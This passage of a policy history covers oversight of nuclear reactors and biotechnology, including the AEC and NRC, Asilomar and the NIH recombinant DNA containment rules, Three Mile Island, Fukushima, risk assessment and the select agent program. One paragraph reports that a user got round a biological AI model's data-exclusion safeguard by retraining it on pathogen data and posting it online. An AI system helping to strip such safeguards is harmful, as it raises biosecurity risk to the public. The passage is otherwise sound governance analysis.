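The 1954 Act made the AEC responsible for both promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety. In 1955 one of its commissioners, Willard Libby, feared that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". Walker and Wellock describe conscientious AEC staff who often imposed safety requirements that the industry opposed. But Congress was pressing the commissioners for results, and they could see whether companies were building reactors. Whether the reactors were safe enough was a matter of judgement, and it was easy to assume that research would eventually settle the open questions.

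Fermi 1, the money taken from LOFT and the secrecy over the semiscale tests all fit this description. So does a dispute in the late 1960s over the warm water that nuclear plants released into rivers and lakes, which can harm fish. The AEC opposed bills that would have let it regulate these releases unless coal plants faced the same rules. It did not want to put nuclear power at a disadvantage, which an agency responsible only for safety would have had no reason to consider.

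After the Fermi 1 permit, congressional staff considered separating the AEC's regulation of nuclear power from its promotion of it, but advised against it, mainly because too few qualified people were available to staff a separate regulator. By the early 1970s critics were comparing the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse. The industry complained that licensing took too long, and after the Arab oil embargo of 1973 President Nixon asked Congress for an agency that could license plants faster. In 1974 Congress passed a law dividing the AEC, with support both from people who wanted stricter regulation and from people who wanted faster regulation. The NRC opened in January 1975.

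The NRC inherited the same licensing work, but no promotional office could overrule it on safety. It now has less protection from the president. The American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC* notes that the Supreme Court has affirmed the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies.

### Approval came before the accidents

People who want to tie oversight to known risks can fairly say that the danger of reactors was known from the start. Doctors learned soon after the 1890s that radiation could cause cancer. BORAX-I exploded in the same month that the Senate debated the 1954 Act. In 1957, before large commercial plants existed, a government study estimated that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* calls this estimate disturbing. It was clear enough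 how a reactor could cause harm, and only the probability of an accident was in doubt.

But in 1954, twelve years before the accident at Fermi 1, Congress required every company to get a permit from the AEC before building a reactor and a licence before loading fuel. These requirements applied whether or not anyone had shown that the particular reactor was dangerous. Experiments informed the AEC's approval decisions.

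The history does not clearly favor precaution either. The 1954 Act relaxed a government monopoly, and Congress passed it mostly to keep the United States ahead of the Soviet Union and Britain. The need for approval also did not prevent a good deal of haste, as the 38 large reactors show.

Hazards did trigger some oversight, but within the licensing system. The deaths at SL-1 led the AEC to check 47 reactors, and the semiscale tests led it to limit the heat in large ones. The AEC could act within months in 1971 because every operating plant already held a licence that it could change.

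## Can trials proceed while the hazard is uncertain? The record of biotechnology

In 1974 a group of leading molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments, although none had harmed anyone. Unlike reactor engineers, who had always known that radioactivity could kill people, the biologists did not know whether their hazard existed. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued strict safety rules for the work, while conceding that the dangers were "purely speculative".

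The experiments used recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They cut the DNA with an enzyme that leaves sticky ends, then attach a foreign gene to a vector, such as a virus or a plasmid (a small ring of DNA found in bacteria), which carries the gene into a host cell. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, which copies the foreign gene every time it divides.

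### The moratorium of 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and might then have put the hybrid into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned to object that this bacterium lives in people. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed that step, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Donald Fredrickson wrote as a participant, because he had run the NIH and issued its rules on this kind of research.

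SV40 had already contaminated early polio vaccines, but the available information on several million recipients showed no change in cancer rates. That was reassuring about the virus itself, but a hybrid might behave differently. By 1973 hybrids had become much easier to make, and scientists at a conference that June asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the danger. The academy put Berg in charge.

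His committee published its answer in *Science* in July 1974. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists to defer experiments that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. It also asked them to defer linking DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to the DNA of other viruses. The committee acknowledged that it was judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and asked the NIH to test the hazards and write guidelines.

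Many scientists protested the moratorium, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It had no legal force. It probably held because the field was small, the signatories were among its most eminent members, and the halt covered only some experiments and lasted seven months.

### The meeting at Asilomar

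About 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to resume paused experiments with recombinant DNA. The experiments they feared were also the ones most likely to show whether the fear was justified.

Many of them also knew little about infection. When one panel proposed elaborate restrictions, the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson asked which of its members had handled organisms that could cause epidemics. The members sheepishly admitted they had too little experience. Anderson and a colleague presented evidence that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, but Fredrickson writes that the debate moved too fast for people to reflect on such findings.

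The biologist Sydney Brenner led a session on how to proceed by using bacteria and vectors too weak to survive outside the laboratory, an approach participants called biological containment. Some of them worked late that night and had a design for a safer viral vector by morning.

On the third evening, lawyers described how courts might hold scientists liable for accidents and warned that government would insist on a say. The scientists became more determined to finish the job themselves. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and the next day only four or five people voted against it, including James Watson, who had signed the letter calling for the moratorium.

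The organisers' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* recommended that most of the work resume, with containment matched as closely as possible to the estimated risk. Safeguards would be strictest at first, and scientists would revise them as methods improved and risk estimates changed. A few experiments would still have to wait, such as those using toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

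### How the NIH guidelines worked

The day after the Asilomar conference ended, an NIH advisory committee adopted its recommendations as interim rules, then spent more than a year writing its own. Most critics of the committee's 1975 draft thought it too lax. NIH director Donald Fredrickson issued the final guidelines on 23 June 1976, and they were considerably stricter than the Asilomar statement. The committee admitted that for the time being the hazards could only be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted upon".

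The National Institutes of Health's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) sets out four levels of physical containment:

| Level | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| P1 | An ordinary laboratory with open benches and standard hygiene |
| P2 | Limited access during experiments; safety cabinets for work that produces a lot of spray |
| P3 | A laboratory separated from public areas, with air flowing inwards; all work with open vessels inside safety cabinets |
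| P4 | A sealed building or zone with air locks and showers; experiments inside gas-tight cabinets with attached gloves; treatment of all waste and exhaust air |

The guidelines also set three levels of biological containment for *E. coli*. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, explains that EK1 meant the K-12 strain with existing vectors, because K-12 does not usually settle in the human bowel. For EK2, scientists had to weaken the bacterium or its vector genetically and show in laboratory tests that the foreign DNA would almost never survive outside the laboratory. EK3 required further tests in animals, including humans or other primates.

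The committee sorted experiments mainly by the source of the foreign DNA. It worried most about "shotgun" experiments, in which a researcher inserts random fragments of an organism's entire DNA and may pick up an unknown harmful gene.

| Source of DNA in a shotgun experiment | Minimum containment |
|---|---|
| Lowest-risk bacteria that naturally exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 and EK1 |
| Plants | P2 and EK1 |
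| Fish and other cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 and EK2 |
| Birds, and mammals other than primates | P3 and EK2 |
| Primates | P3 and EK3, or P4 and EK2 |

Containment requirements were stricter if the source of the DNA made a potent toxin or carried disease. They also rose the more closely the source was related to humans, partly because primate tissue might contain viruses that infect people. A researcher who purified a single harmless fragment could drop one level of either physical or biological containment. By January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval, so most shotgun work with primate DNA had to take place in the few P4 laboratories.

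The guidelines banned several kinds of experiment, including any deliberate release of an engineered organism. For permitted work, the scientist in charge first assessed the danger and proposed containment levels. A committee at the scientist's institution certified the facilities. The NIH panel that judged the grant application for scientific merit then assessed the hazard itself and could refer disputes to the advisory committee. That committee also evaluated every weakened strain before the NIH director certified it. A scientist who broke the rules could lose NIH funding.

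For anyone who depended on NIH money this was a form of prior approval, and reviewers applied it before anyone had shown a hazard.

### Why the barriers had to be combined

A later edition of the guidelines, in *Appendix I. Biological Containment*, sets the limit for EK2 at one host cell in 100 million (10^8) perpetuating the cloned DNA outside the laboratory. But a litre of dense culture can hold about 10^12 bacteria, so if all of it spilled, about 10,000 (10^12 ÷ 10^8) could still perpetuate the DNA.

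The NIH estimated that safety cabinets could reduce exposure to airborne droplets by a factor of 10,000. If a cabinet cut the number of escaping bacteria by the same factor, one would survive on average instead of 10,000. A more typical accident might involve 1,000 bacteria. With the EK2 limit alone, any would survive in only about one in 100,000 such accidents.

This multiplication works only if the barriers fail independently. A careless technician might let an ordinary, hardy strain contaminate the culture and also leave the cabinet open. A flask that breaks on the way to the steriliser bypasses the cabinet. Bacteria also reproduce, so even one survivor could matter if the foreign gene gave it an advantage.

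The NIH thought such an advantage unlikely, because carrying a useless gene normally slows a bacterium's growth. It calculated that a strain growing 10% more slowly than its natural competitors would fall from 90% of a population to one in a million in about 200 generations. Antibiotic resistance was an obvious exception, because a resistance gene helps a bacterium survive in a patient taking the drug.

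### The polyoma experiments

Two NIH virologists, Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe, who was also on the advisory committee, tested one of the feared accidents directly. They and their colleagues put the complete DNA of polyoma virus into weakened *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice to see whether the mice would catch the virus.

Polyoma was a good choice because it infects mice readily and causes tumours in newborn laboratory animals but, Singer notes, does not appear to infect people. The guidelines put this work in the top category, so the team did it in a P4 laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, a former centre of biological weapons research. The researchers tested the mice's blood for antibodies to polyoma, which would reveal an infection even in a mouse that looked healthy.

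As controls, the researchers gave other mice the virus itself or its bare DNA. These mice became infected, so the test could detect an infection. The mice that ate the engineered bacteria or were injected with them did not become infected. Purified plasmids containing one copy of the viral DNA were also harmless, but the viral DNA infected mice once it was cut free of the plasmid. The viral genes therefore still worked, and the plasmid was preventing infection.

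In one arrangement, the team inserted two copies of the polyoma DNA, end to end, into a virus that attacks bacteria. Mice injected with this virus did catch polyoma, though it was far less infectious than polyoma itself. A mouse cell can probably splice one complete viral genome out of two adjoining copies. Critics of the guidelines pointed out that a bacterial virus had carried an animal disease into an animal by a previously unknown route. Supporters replied that the infection had required an injection, and that natural polyoma was much more dangerous than anything the team had made from it.

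The negative results were strong evidence that gut bacteria would not spread a tumour virus, the accident that had worried Pollack. But the experiments tested only one virus in one species, and a different gene, such as one for a toxin, could have done harm in another way.

### Relaxing the rules, 1978 to 1982

The NIH first substantially relaxed its rules at the end of 1978, a few months before Rowe and Martin's team published its results, so that decision rested largely on other evidence and on expert argument.

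In 1977 specialists of a kind that had been scarce at Asilomar met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that there was no serious risk of *E. coli* K-12 turning into a dangerous gut pathogen. K-12 came from a Stanford patient in the 1920s and had been grown in laboratories ever since. The Harvard Crimson's *Darwin, Pasteur and the Andromeda Strain* gives a general reason to expect such a strain to be weak. Disease-causing bacteria often lose their virulence when people grow them in artificial conditions, because natural selection adapts them to the laboratory and makes them less able to live in a host. Researchers also discovered in 1977 that most animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so a bacterium with a random piece of animal DNA would seldom make a working animal protein.

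In 1980 the NIH moved most E. coli K-12 experiments to the lowest containment levels, and in 1981 it exempted most of them from its recombinant DNA guidelines. In 1982 it replaced the remaining bans with case-by-case review, but rejected a proposal to make the guidelines voluntary.

Scientists could also point to years of work without a known illness. This was weaker evidence than it sounds, because strict containment would have prevented most exposure, so few people would have fallen ill even if the organisms were dangerous. It became more convincing as the NIH relaxed the rules in steps and people still did not fall ill.

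### Taking engineered organisms outdoors

None of this evidence showed what would happen if scientists deliberately released engineered organisms. A weak strain was safer in a laboratory, but a bacterium meant to protect crops has to survive in a field. Fogelman (1987) said in *Regulating Biotechnology Research* that such experiments "pose a unique problem".

According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *New Developments in Biotechnology* (1988), the dispute began in 1982, when Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos of the University of California, Berkeley, proposed to field-test bacteria intended to reduce frost damage to crops. *Pseudomonas syringae*, a bacterium common on leaves, makes a protein that helps ice crystals form. Lindow and Panopoulos removed the gene for this protein. They hoped that the resulting "ice-minus" bacteria, sprayed on potato plants before a frost, would crowd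 out the ordinary ones. Bacteria without the gene already existed in nature.

The NIH approved the test in 1983. The activist Jeremy Rifkin sued, and in 1984 a federal judge blocked the test because the agency had not properly examined its effects on the environment. An appeals court upheld this part of the decision the next year.

A company called Advanced Genetic Sciences meanwhile planned a similar test on strawberries in Monterey County, California. It had a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which treated the bacteria as a pesticide. The company had not told residents about the plan, and its officials later blamed themselves for that. The county blocked the test. The EPA then suspended the permit after learning that the company had already injected the bacteria into trees on its roof without permission.

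The company finally sprayed a strawberry patch in Brentwood, California, on 24 April 1987, after vandals had pulled up many of the plants during the night. Lindow's potato test followed within days. Monitoring found little spread of the bacteria beyond the plots, and the treated potatoes had less frost damage.

A trial on a small plot could show whether the bacteria survived and how far they drifted. A larger worry was that ice-forming bacteria might help to produce rain, so replacing them over whole regions might change the weather, and a small trial could not settle that. The rooftop injections also showed that a staged programme depends on people obeying the limits of each stage.

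The European Union first required staged releases of genetically modified organisms in a 1990 directive, which it replaced in 2001. Under the "step by step" principle, developers may reduce containment and increase the scale of release only gradually, and only if evaluation of the earlier steps shows that the next one is acceptable for health and the environment. A developer needs a national authority's consent for an experimental release and a separate approval to sell the organism, which must first have been field-tested. This is probably the clearest example in law of controlled experimentation as a general rule, though officials must still judge how far results from a few fields apply to a whole continent.

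### What the scientists left out

A group called Science for the People sent an open letter to the Asilomar meeting. The bacterial geneticists and molecular biologists who wrote it did not believe their profession could regulate the technology wisely on its own, and they wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The participants, most of whom Berg had chosen for their scientific expertise, never formally discussed the letter.

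*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015) notes that the organisers also explicitly excluded military uses and the genetic engineering of humans. This kept the agenda short enough for four days, and the participants might well have failed to agree on anything broader. But it left out some of the most serious objections. In Time's *Doomsday*, the biochemist Erwin Chargaff asks whether a few scientists have the right to counteract "the evolutionary wisdom of millions of years". The microbiologist Bernard Davis was so sure of the technique's safety that he publicly offered to drink recombinant DNA, but doing so would not have answered Chargaff, whose question was partly about who should decide.

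Defenders could reply that scientists had raised the alarm themselves, before any accident, even though this set back their own work. They had also let reporters into Asilomar. Before issuing the guidelines, Fredrickson held a public meeting with advisers on law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment. This was an improvement on the secrecy of the US Atomic Energy Commission. But scientists had already chosen the main question, how to prevent accidental infection, and the public was mostly commenting on a scheme designed to answer it. The NIH published its draft environmental study only after the guidelines were in force, arguing that delaying them would have increased the chance of an escape.

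The rules also had a large gap, because the original guidelines were binding only on research that the NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982). By early 1977 the National Science Foundation, the Defense Department and two other agencies had applied them to their own grants, but private companies could ignore them. The NIH argued that a law would cover everyone but would be slow to pass and hard to change. In April 1976 the Federation of American Scientists described a similar fear among scientists that politicians would turn sensible guidelines into rigid regulations.

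In 1977, Cambridge, Massachusetts, required every laboratory in the city to follow the NIH guidelines and a few extra requirements. It acted on the advice of a panel of residents who had no special training in the subject. The panel let the research go ahead, which is good evidence that public involvement need not end in a ban.

The exclusion of weapons looks worse in hindsight. The NIH relied on a US government lawyer's opinion that the international treaty against biological weapons already prohibited making them with recombinant DNA. The Soviet Union had signed that treaty but was secretly building a huge weapons programme. Containment rules are designed for scientists who want to keep an organism inside the laboratory, and they offer little protection against a government that wants to use it as a weapon.

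### The 2025 anniversary meeting

Scientists and scholars returned to the area in February 2025 for the conference's fiftieth anniversary, this time without trying to agree on one statement. After three months of drafting, they published 27 "entreaties", each supported by at least 10% of attendees, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. Because the threshold was so low, an entreaty's publication shows that it had some support but not whether most participants agreed with it.

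One entreaty condemns biological weapons, a subject the organisers kept off the agenda in 1975. Another proposes ways to judge the hazards of releasing engineered organisms. Farmers in the United States now use nitrogen-fixing bacteria on millions of acres. Some participants wanted "environmental safety levels" for open land and water, like those for laboratories.

The participants also discussed AI models that design biological molecules. The developers of one such model, Evo 2, attempted a form of containment by leaving the sequences of known human viral pathogens out of its training data. This containment failed within a month of the model's publication, when a user added pathogen data and posted the altered model online. An entreaty on AI suggests restricting access to biological data in tiers modelled on biosafety levels, but concedes that this would not be enough by itself.

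### Controls on conjecture, loosened by evidence

The usual account, that scientists imposed controls because of a conjecture and relaxed them when evidence came in, is mostly right. In 1974 the biologists had imagined several ways harm could occur but had almost no evidence, so the risk was not yet known. Biotechnology is therefore not a precedent for regulating only known risks, because the controls came before the evidence.

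The conjecture did, however, draw on microbiologists' long experience with natural pathogens, and the NIH based its four levels on existing precautions for them. Some of the evidence also predated the controls. Anderson's findings on K-12 were available at Asilomar, and the first rules might have been milder if more infection specialists had attended. Some of the precautions were worth having anyway. Before the controversy, researchers routinely handled viruses on open benches and sucked cultures into pipettes by mouth. Grace reports that Berg considers better laboratory safety one of Asilomar's most important results.

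The guidelines were also unusually easy to relax. The NIH could change them without going to Congress, the scientists who wanted looser rules were producing the evidence themselves, and Rowe and Martin could test a frightening possibility on mice inside a sealed laboratory.

The guidelines let useful research continue while scientists learned that most of the feared organisms were harmless, so nobody knows whether the same barriers would have contained more dangerous ones.

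## Does monitoring find hazards before they cause serious harm?

A government that waits for signs of danger needs people who will notice them in time. At every operating nuclear power plant in the United States, two NRC inspectors work on site, and the plant's operator must report certain faults within hours. American monitoring of dangerous microbes is similar in some ways, but it starts from a list of organisms already known to be harmful.

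### How the NRC watches a reactor

Specialists from the NRC's regional offices and headquarters support the two resident inspectors with larger inspections. According to NRC's *ROP Framework*, operators also report figures every three months, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation. Inspectors check these figures and examine matters the figures don't cover, including how well operators find and fix their own faults.

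Federal rules require nuclear plant operators to report some events without waiting for the quarterly figures. eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* gives an operator one hour to tell the NRC that it has declared an emergency, four hours to report that safety systems have unexpectedly shut down a running reactor, and eight hours to report serious damage to a main safety barrier. Operators then submit written reports, which several industry commenters quoted in the Federal Register (2021) called a primary source of information about operating experience. An operator usually doesn't have to report the failure of a single component if a working backup could do its job. This spares the NRC many calls about trivial faults, but a backup of the same design may have the same defect.

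The NRC grades each figure and each inspection finding green, white, yellow or red, in rising order of concern. The grades place a plant in one of five columns, which NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026) links to the agency's response:

| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only green results, or white findings that the company identified itself | Routine inspections |
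| 2 | One or more other white results | An extra inspection to review the company's explanation of the cause |
| 3 | One yellow result | A wider inspection, which also looks for the same problem elsewhere in the plant |
| 4 | Several yellow results or one red | A broad inspection that covers the company's safety culture; a meeting between the company and the commissioners, normally within six months |
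| 5 | Unacceptable performance | Possible orders to shut down, or suspension of the licence |

A company has a reason to look for faults, because it can stay in the first column if it finds a white-level fault itself. The NRC also counts minor findings. If inspectors trace 20 findings in a year to human performance, the agency records a wider problem at the plant.

The NRC's colour system, which dates from 2000, is hazard-triggered oversight, with the triggers and responses written down in advance. But the NRC doesn't need a trigger to enter a plant, because inspection is a permanent condition of running a reactor. In 1977 the NRC already received event reports but had not yet begun to station inspectors at plants.

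### Davis-Besse in 1977 and Three Mile Island in 1979

On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a six-month-old nuclear plant in Ohio. Babcock & Wilcox supplied its reactor and those at Three Mile Island. In this type of reactor, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators. A tank called the pressuriser keeps the pressure steady, and the relief valve on top of it opens if the pressure rises too far.

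That evening a false signal cut off the water supply to a steam generator. The water in the reactor heated up and expanded, and the relief valve opened. The valve then failed to close because a relay was missing from its control circuit, according to a later NRC catalogue of accident precursors. Precursors are minor events that involve some of the steps leading to a serious accident.

As water escaped through the valve, the pressure fell by more than half in 21 minutes. At that pressure the remaining water began to boil, and steam pushed water up into the pressuriser. The gauge there showed plenty of water even though the reactor was losing it. The operators had learned never to let the pressuriser fill completely, so they shut off the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water.

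Eighteen months later, operators at Three Mile Island fell into the same trap.

| Step | Davis-Besse, 1977 | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor power at the start | 9% | 97% |
| First problem | Loss of water supply to a steam generator | Loss of water supply to both steam generators |
| Relief valve | Opened and stuck | Opened and stuck |
| Operators' mistake | Stopped the emergency water because the pressuriser looked full | Cut back the emergency water for the same reason |
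| Time until they closed a backup valve | About 20 minutes | 2 hours 22 minutes |
| Damage to the core | None | About half melted |

Davis-Besse was running at low power, so its fuel gave off less heat after the shutdown, and the crew worked out fairly quickly that the valve was open. At Three Mile Island, a light on the control panel went off when the valve lost electric power, and the operators took this to mean the valve had closed. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse in 1977, defends the Three Mile Island operators in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*.

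Several people had understood the danger in the meantime. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, wrote that the same event at full power would make it "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would be uncovered. He wanted the company to tell operators to leave the emergency pumps running. Colleagues worried that this might overfill the system and passed the question to a manager, who did not settle it. The company had still not sent new instructions by March 1979.

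The NRC did little better. In a notice, it listed the Davis-Besse event under "valve malfunctions", which drew attention to the hardware rather than the operators' mistake. In January 1978 an NRC official described how a misleading water level could lead operators to cut off the cooling, but the agency did not warn the utilities. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, pursued problems at Davis-Besse for months and finally took them to two commissioners six days before the Three Mile Island accident.

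President Carter's commission on the accident found that relief valves had stuck open nine times before at Babcock & Wilcox plants. The company had not told its customers. *Three Mile Island* (1980), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, says that the NRC had long known about many of the deficiencies behind the accident but had thought most of them unimportant, given its approach to licensing and design. That approach focused on the sudden break of a large pipe. A plant that could survive a large break seemed certain to survive a small leak, but this was true only if the operators left the pumps on.

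In his memo, Dunn described the accident, named the mistake and proposed a remedy that cost almost nothing. Hindsight makes any warning look clearer than it was, and the NRC received a great many reports about broken valves, but Dunn's memo was not lost among them.

After Three Mile Island the NRC set up an office to study operating experience, and the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

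### The corroded reactor lid

Under the new arrangements, serious corrosion also went undetected at Davis-Besse until March 2002, when workers repairing the reactor's lid found that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Operators add the acid to the cooling water to help control the chain reaction. Less than half an inch of stainless-steel lining was holding back the water. A later analysis for the NRC suggested that the lining might have burst within another two to thirteen months of operation, causing a serious leak.

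Signs of the leak had been building up for years. Filters in the air monitors inside the containment building clogged with boric acid and rust, and staff had to change them every day or two instead of every month. Photographs from 2000 showed rust-coloured deposits running down the lid. The company, FirstEnergy, treated these as maintenance problems. The NRC considered the plant a good performer, so it asked fewer questions there than it might have elsewhere.

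In early 2001 engineers at another plant, Oconee in South Carolina, found dangerous cracks in the tubes that carry control rods through the lid, and this eventually led to the discovery. That August the NRC wrote to every plant with a similar reactor. It wanted those most at risk to inspect their lids by the end of the year. FirstEnergy asked to wait until its next refuelling shutdown, at the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to close its plant sooner but then accepted a compromise date of 16 February. The agency's inspector general later concluded that the wish to spare FirstEnergy money had strongly influenced the decision.

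The monitoring worked in part. The NRC learned of a fault at one plant, warned the others and set a deadline, and the resulting inspection found a hole that nobody was looking for. The hole should have been found sooner, and it was found only because the same lid also had cracks. The NRC had allowed more time partly because of what the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, told it. In 2006 FirstEnergy accepted responsibility for false statements its employees had made to the NRC about earlier inspections, and agreed to pay $28 million.

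### Tsunami warnings at Fukushima

The designers of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan planned for a tsunami of about 3 metres, and in 2002 its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), raised the figure to 5.7 metres. That same year, a government panel of earthquake scientists said that a great tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench off the north-east coast, including the stretch off Fukushima, where historical records showed no such earthquake.

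In 2008 TEPCO's engineers modelled a large offshore earthquake and estimated that its tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The main reactor buildings stood 10 metres above the sea. Managers put off any protective work and asked a committee of civil engineers to study the method further. TEPCO gave the 15.7-metre figure to its regulator on 7 March 2011. Four days later a tsunami of about that height flooded most of the emergency generators and switchboards, and three reactors melted down.

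The managers had some grounds to doubt the panel's prediction. Seismologists disagreed about it, and the earthquake that came was much larger than the one the engineers had modelled. In 2025 Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former TEPCO executives, after lower courts had found the prediction too unreliable to oblige the executives to shut the plant. Investigators for the Japanese parliament, however, called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the company and its regulators. The main regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, an arrangement Congress had ended in the United States in 1974.

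A doubtful warning can easily justify a cheap precaution even if it doesn't justify an expensive one. TEPCO could have fitted watertight doors or put spare generators uphill, without closing the plant, while the experts argued. One air-cooled generator on slightly higher ground survived the flood and supplied enough power to save reactors 5 and 6.

### Estimating the chance of an accident

Meltdowns are too rare for engineers to measure the risk by counting them, so they use probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chance of a rare accident from failures that happen often enough to count. They list the events that could start an accident, trace what might go wrong next, and multiply the probabilities along each path. They then add the probabilities of all the paths that end in core damage to estimate the plant's yearly risk.

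Suppose a plant loses its outside electricity once in 20 years and has two emergency generators, each of which fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail to start one time in 10,000. The plant would therefore lose all power once in 200,000 years (0.05 × 0.0001 = 0.000005 a year).

The nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen led the first full study of this kind, which the NRC published in 1975. It found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that dominated licensing. The accident at Three Mile Island bore out this warning. The study's overall figures were less trustworthy, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary after reviewers complained that the authors had greatly understated the uncertainty.

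At the US benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years, the world's roughly 400 reactors would have one every 25 years on average (10,000 ÷ 400). The accidents would happen at irregular intervals, so in any given 25 years the chance of none would be about 37%, and the chance of two or more about 26%.

By the mid-2020s the world's power reactors had run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the benchmark implies about two accidents. The three well-known accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima, destroyed five reactor cores. If the true average were two accidents, the chance of at least three would be about 32%, so this record does not refute the benchmark. Including Fermi 1 and two partial meltdowns at Saint-Laurent in France raises the count to six, and the chance of at least six would be less than 2%.

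Neither count is quite fair, because the benchmark is a target for modern designs and no American regulator would have licensed the Chernobyl reactor. But the world's reactors have probably had somewhat more than one accident per 10,000 reactor-years. That is still far below the one per 400 that American insurers seemed to expect in the 1970s, when US plants had run for only a few hundred reactor-years and had already had one meltdown.

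Shared causes of failure can make the calculated risk too low. Suppose 5% of the generator failures come from causes that disable both machines, such as contaminated fuel or a flood. Both then fail in about 5.9 of every 10,000 attempts instead of one, and the plant loses all power about once in 34,000 years. Adding a third generator hardly helps. If failures were independent, all three would fail once in a million attempts, but the shared cause alone disables them five times in 10,000, which is 500 times as often.

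At Fukushima, the shared cause of failure was flooding from a tsunami. Layers of sand inland show that a huge tsunami also struck this coast in 869. If such a wave comes once in 1,000 years and floods almost every generator, it gives the plant a yearly meltdown risk of one in 1,000. That is ten times the benchmark, however reliable the pumps are when there is no flood.

A shared cause can also damage several reactors at once. If every accident destroyed three cores, 400 reactors could meet the per-core benchmark with one accident every 75 years instead of every 25. A longer period without an accident would then be weaker evidence of safety, because each accident would destroy three cores instead of one.

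Event reports improve these estimates by showing how often pumps and valves fail, but they help much less with estimating the risk of a kind of flood that nobody at the plant has seen.

### The list of dangerous pathogens

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with links to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by post from a commercial supplier. The next year Congress told the government to control shipments of dangerous organisms. In 2001 someone posted anthrax to journalists and senators, killing five people. Congress then required laboratories to register before they could possess dangerous organisms. The FBI eventually blamed a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory, whose job gave him access to anthrax.

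The resulting Federal Select Agent Program covers more than 80 pathogens and toxins, according to *Catching bugs*, a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023). A laboratory must register for each one it wants to use. The FBI checks staff backgrounds, and the laboratory must have plans to prevent theft and infection and to deal with accidents. Government inspectors visit before the first registration and before each renewal, which happens every three years. They also visit at least once between renewals, often unannounced, and again after a pathogen or toxin is lost or released.

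Between 2003 and 2016, the programme suspended or revoked ten registrations; about 300 organisations were registered in 2016. Some experiments, such as making a listed pathogen resistant to drugs, also need special permission. From 2014 to 2021, officials received 113 requests for experiments that might need this permission, found that 20 did and refused eight.

Anderson-Samways and Acharya conclude that the programme has probably made the country safer. The figures show that inspectors found serious violations and acted on them, but not how many outbreaks or thefts this prevented. Much of the favourable evidence comes from interviews with three former officials of the agency that helps run the programme.

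The institute's main criticism is that the programme hardly anticipates new hazards, and Anderson-Samways and Acharya found no evidence that it tries to. Congress created it in response to attacks with known organisms, and its list of known organisms cannot include one that nobody has made yet. An engineered pathogen might be far more dangerous than anything on the list. Reformers had proposed assessing the risk of each piece of research instead, but none of their proposals had taken effect by 2023. Other US policies covered some engineered pathogens, but only in federally funded work, which is much the same gap that the NIH left in 1976.

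Canada keeps a list too, but it also requires a licence for potentially dangerous research on new, engineered pathogens. Applicants must assess the risks and plan how to control them. As the biologists at Asilomar found, experts may disagree widely about the risks of an organism that doesn't yet exist. The American programme is also slightly less backward-looking than the criticism suggests. It requires permission to combine certain genes from the two SARS viruses, although no such hybrid is known to have started an outbreak.

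Monitoring can miss even the organisms on a programme's list. In May 2015 a private company in Maryland grew live anthrax from a sample that the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had sent out as dead. Dugway had been making the same mistake for about a decade, in shipments to well over 100 laboratories, though nobody fell ill. The programme's rules applied to live anthrax, so staff shipped samples they wrongly believed were dead without the usual controls.

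### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

A controlled trial produces warnings only if the people running it report them. In the late 1990s, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested a gene therapy for a rare liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. They put a working copy of the faulty gene into a weakened cold virus and gave it to 18 volunteers in six groups, raising the dose from one group to the next. Jesse Gelsinger, the last volunteer, was 18 and had a mild form of the disorder that he controlled with diet and medicine. He received the virus on 13 September 1999, suffered a massive immune reaction and died four days later.

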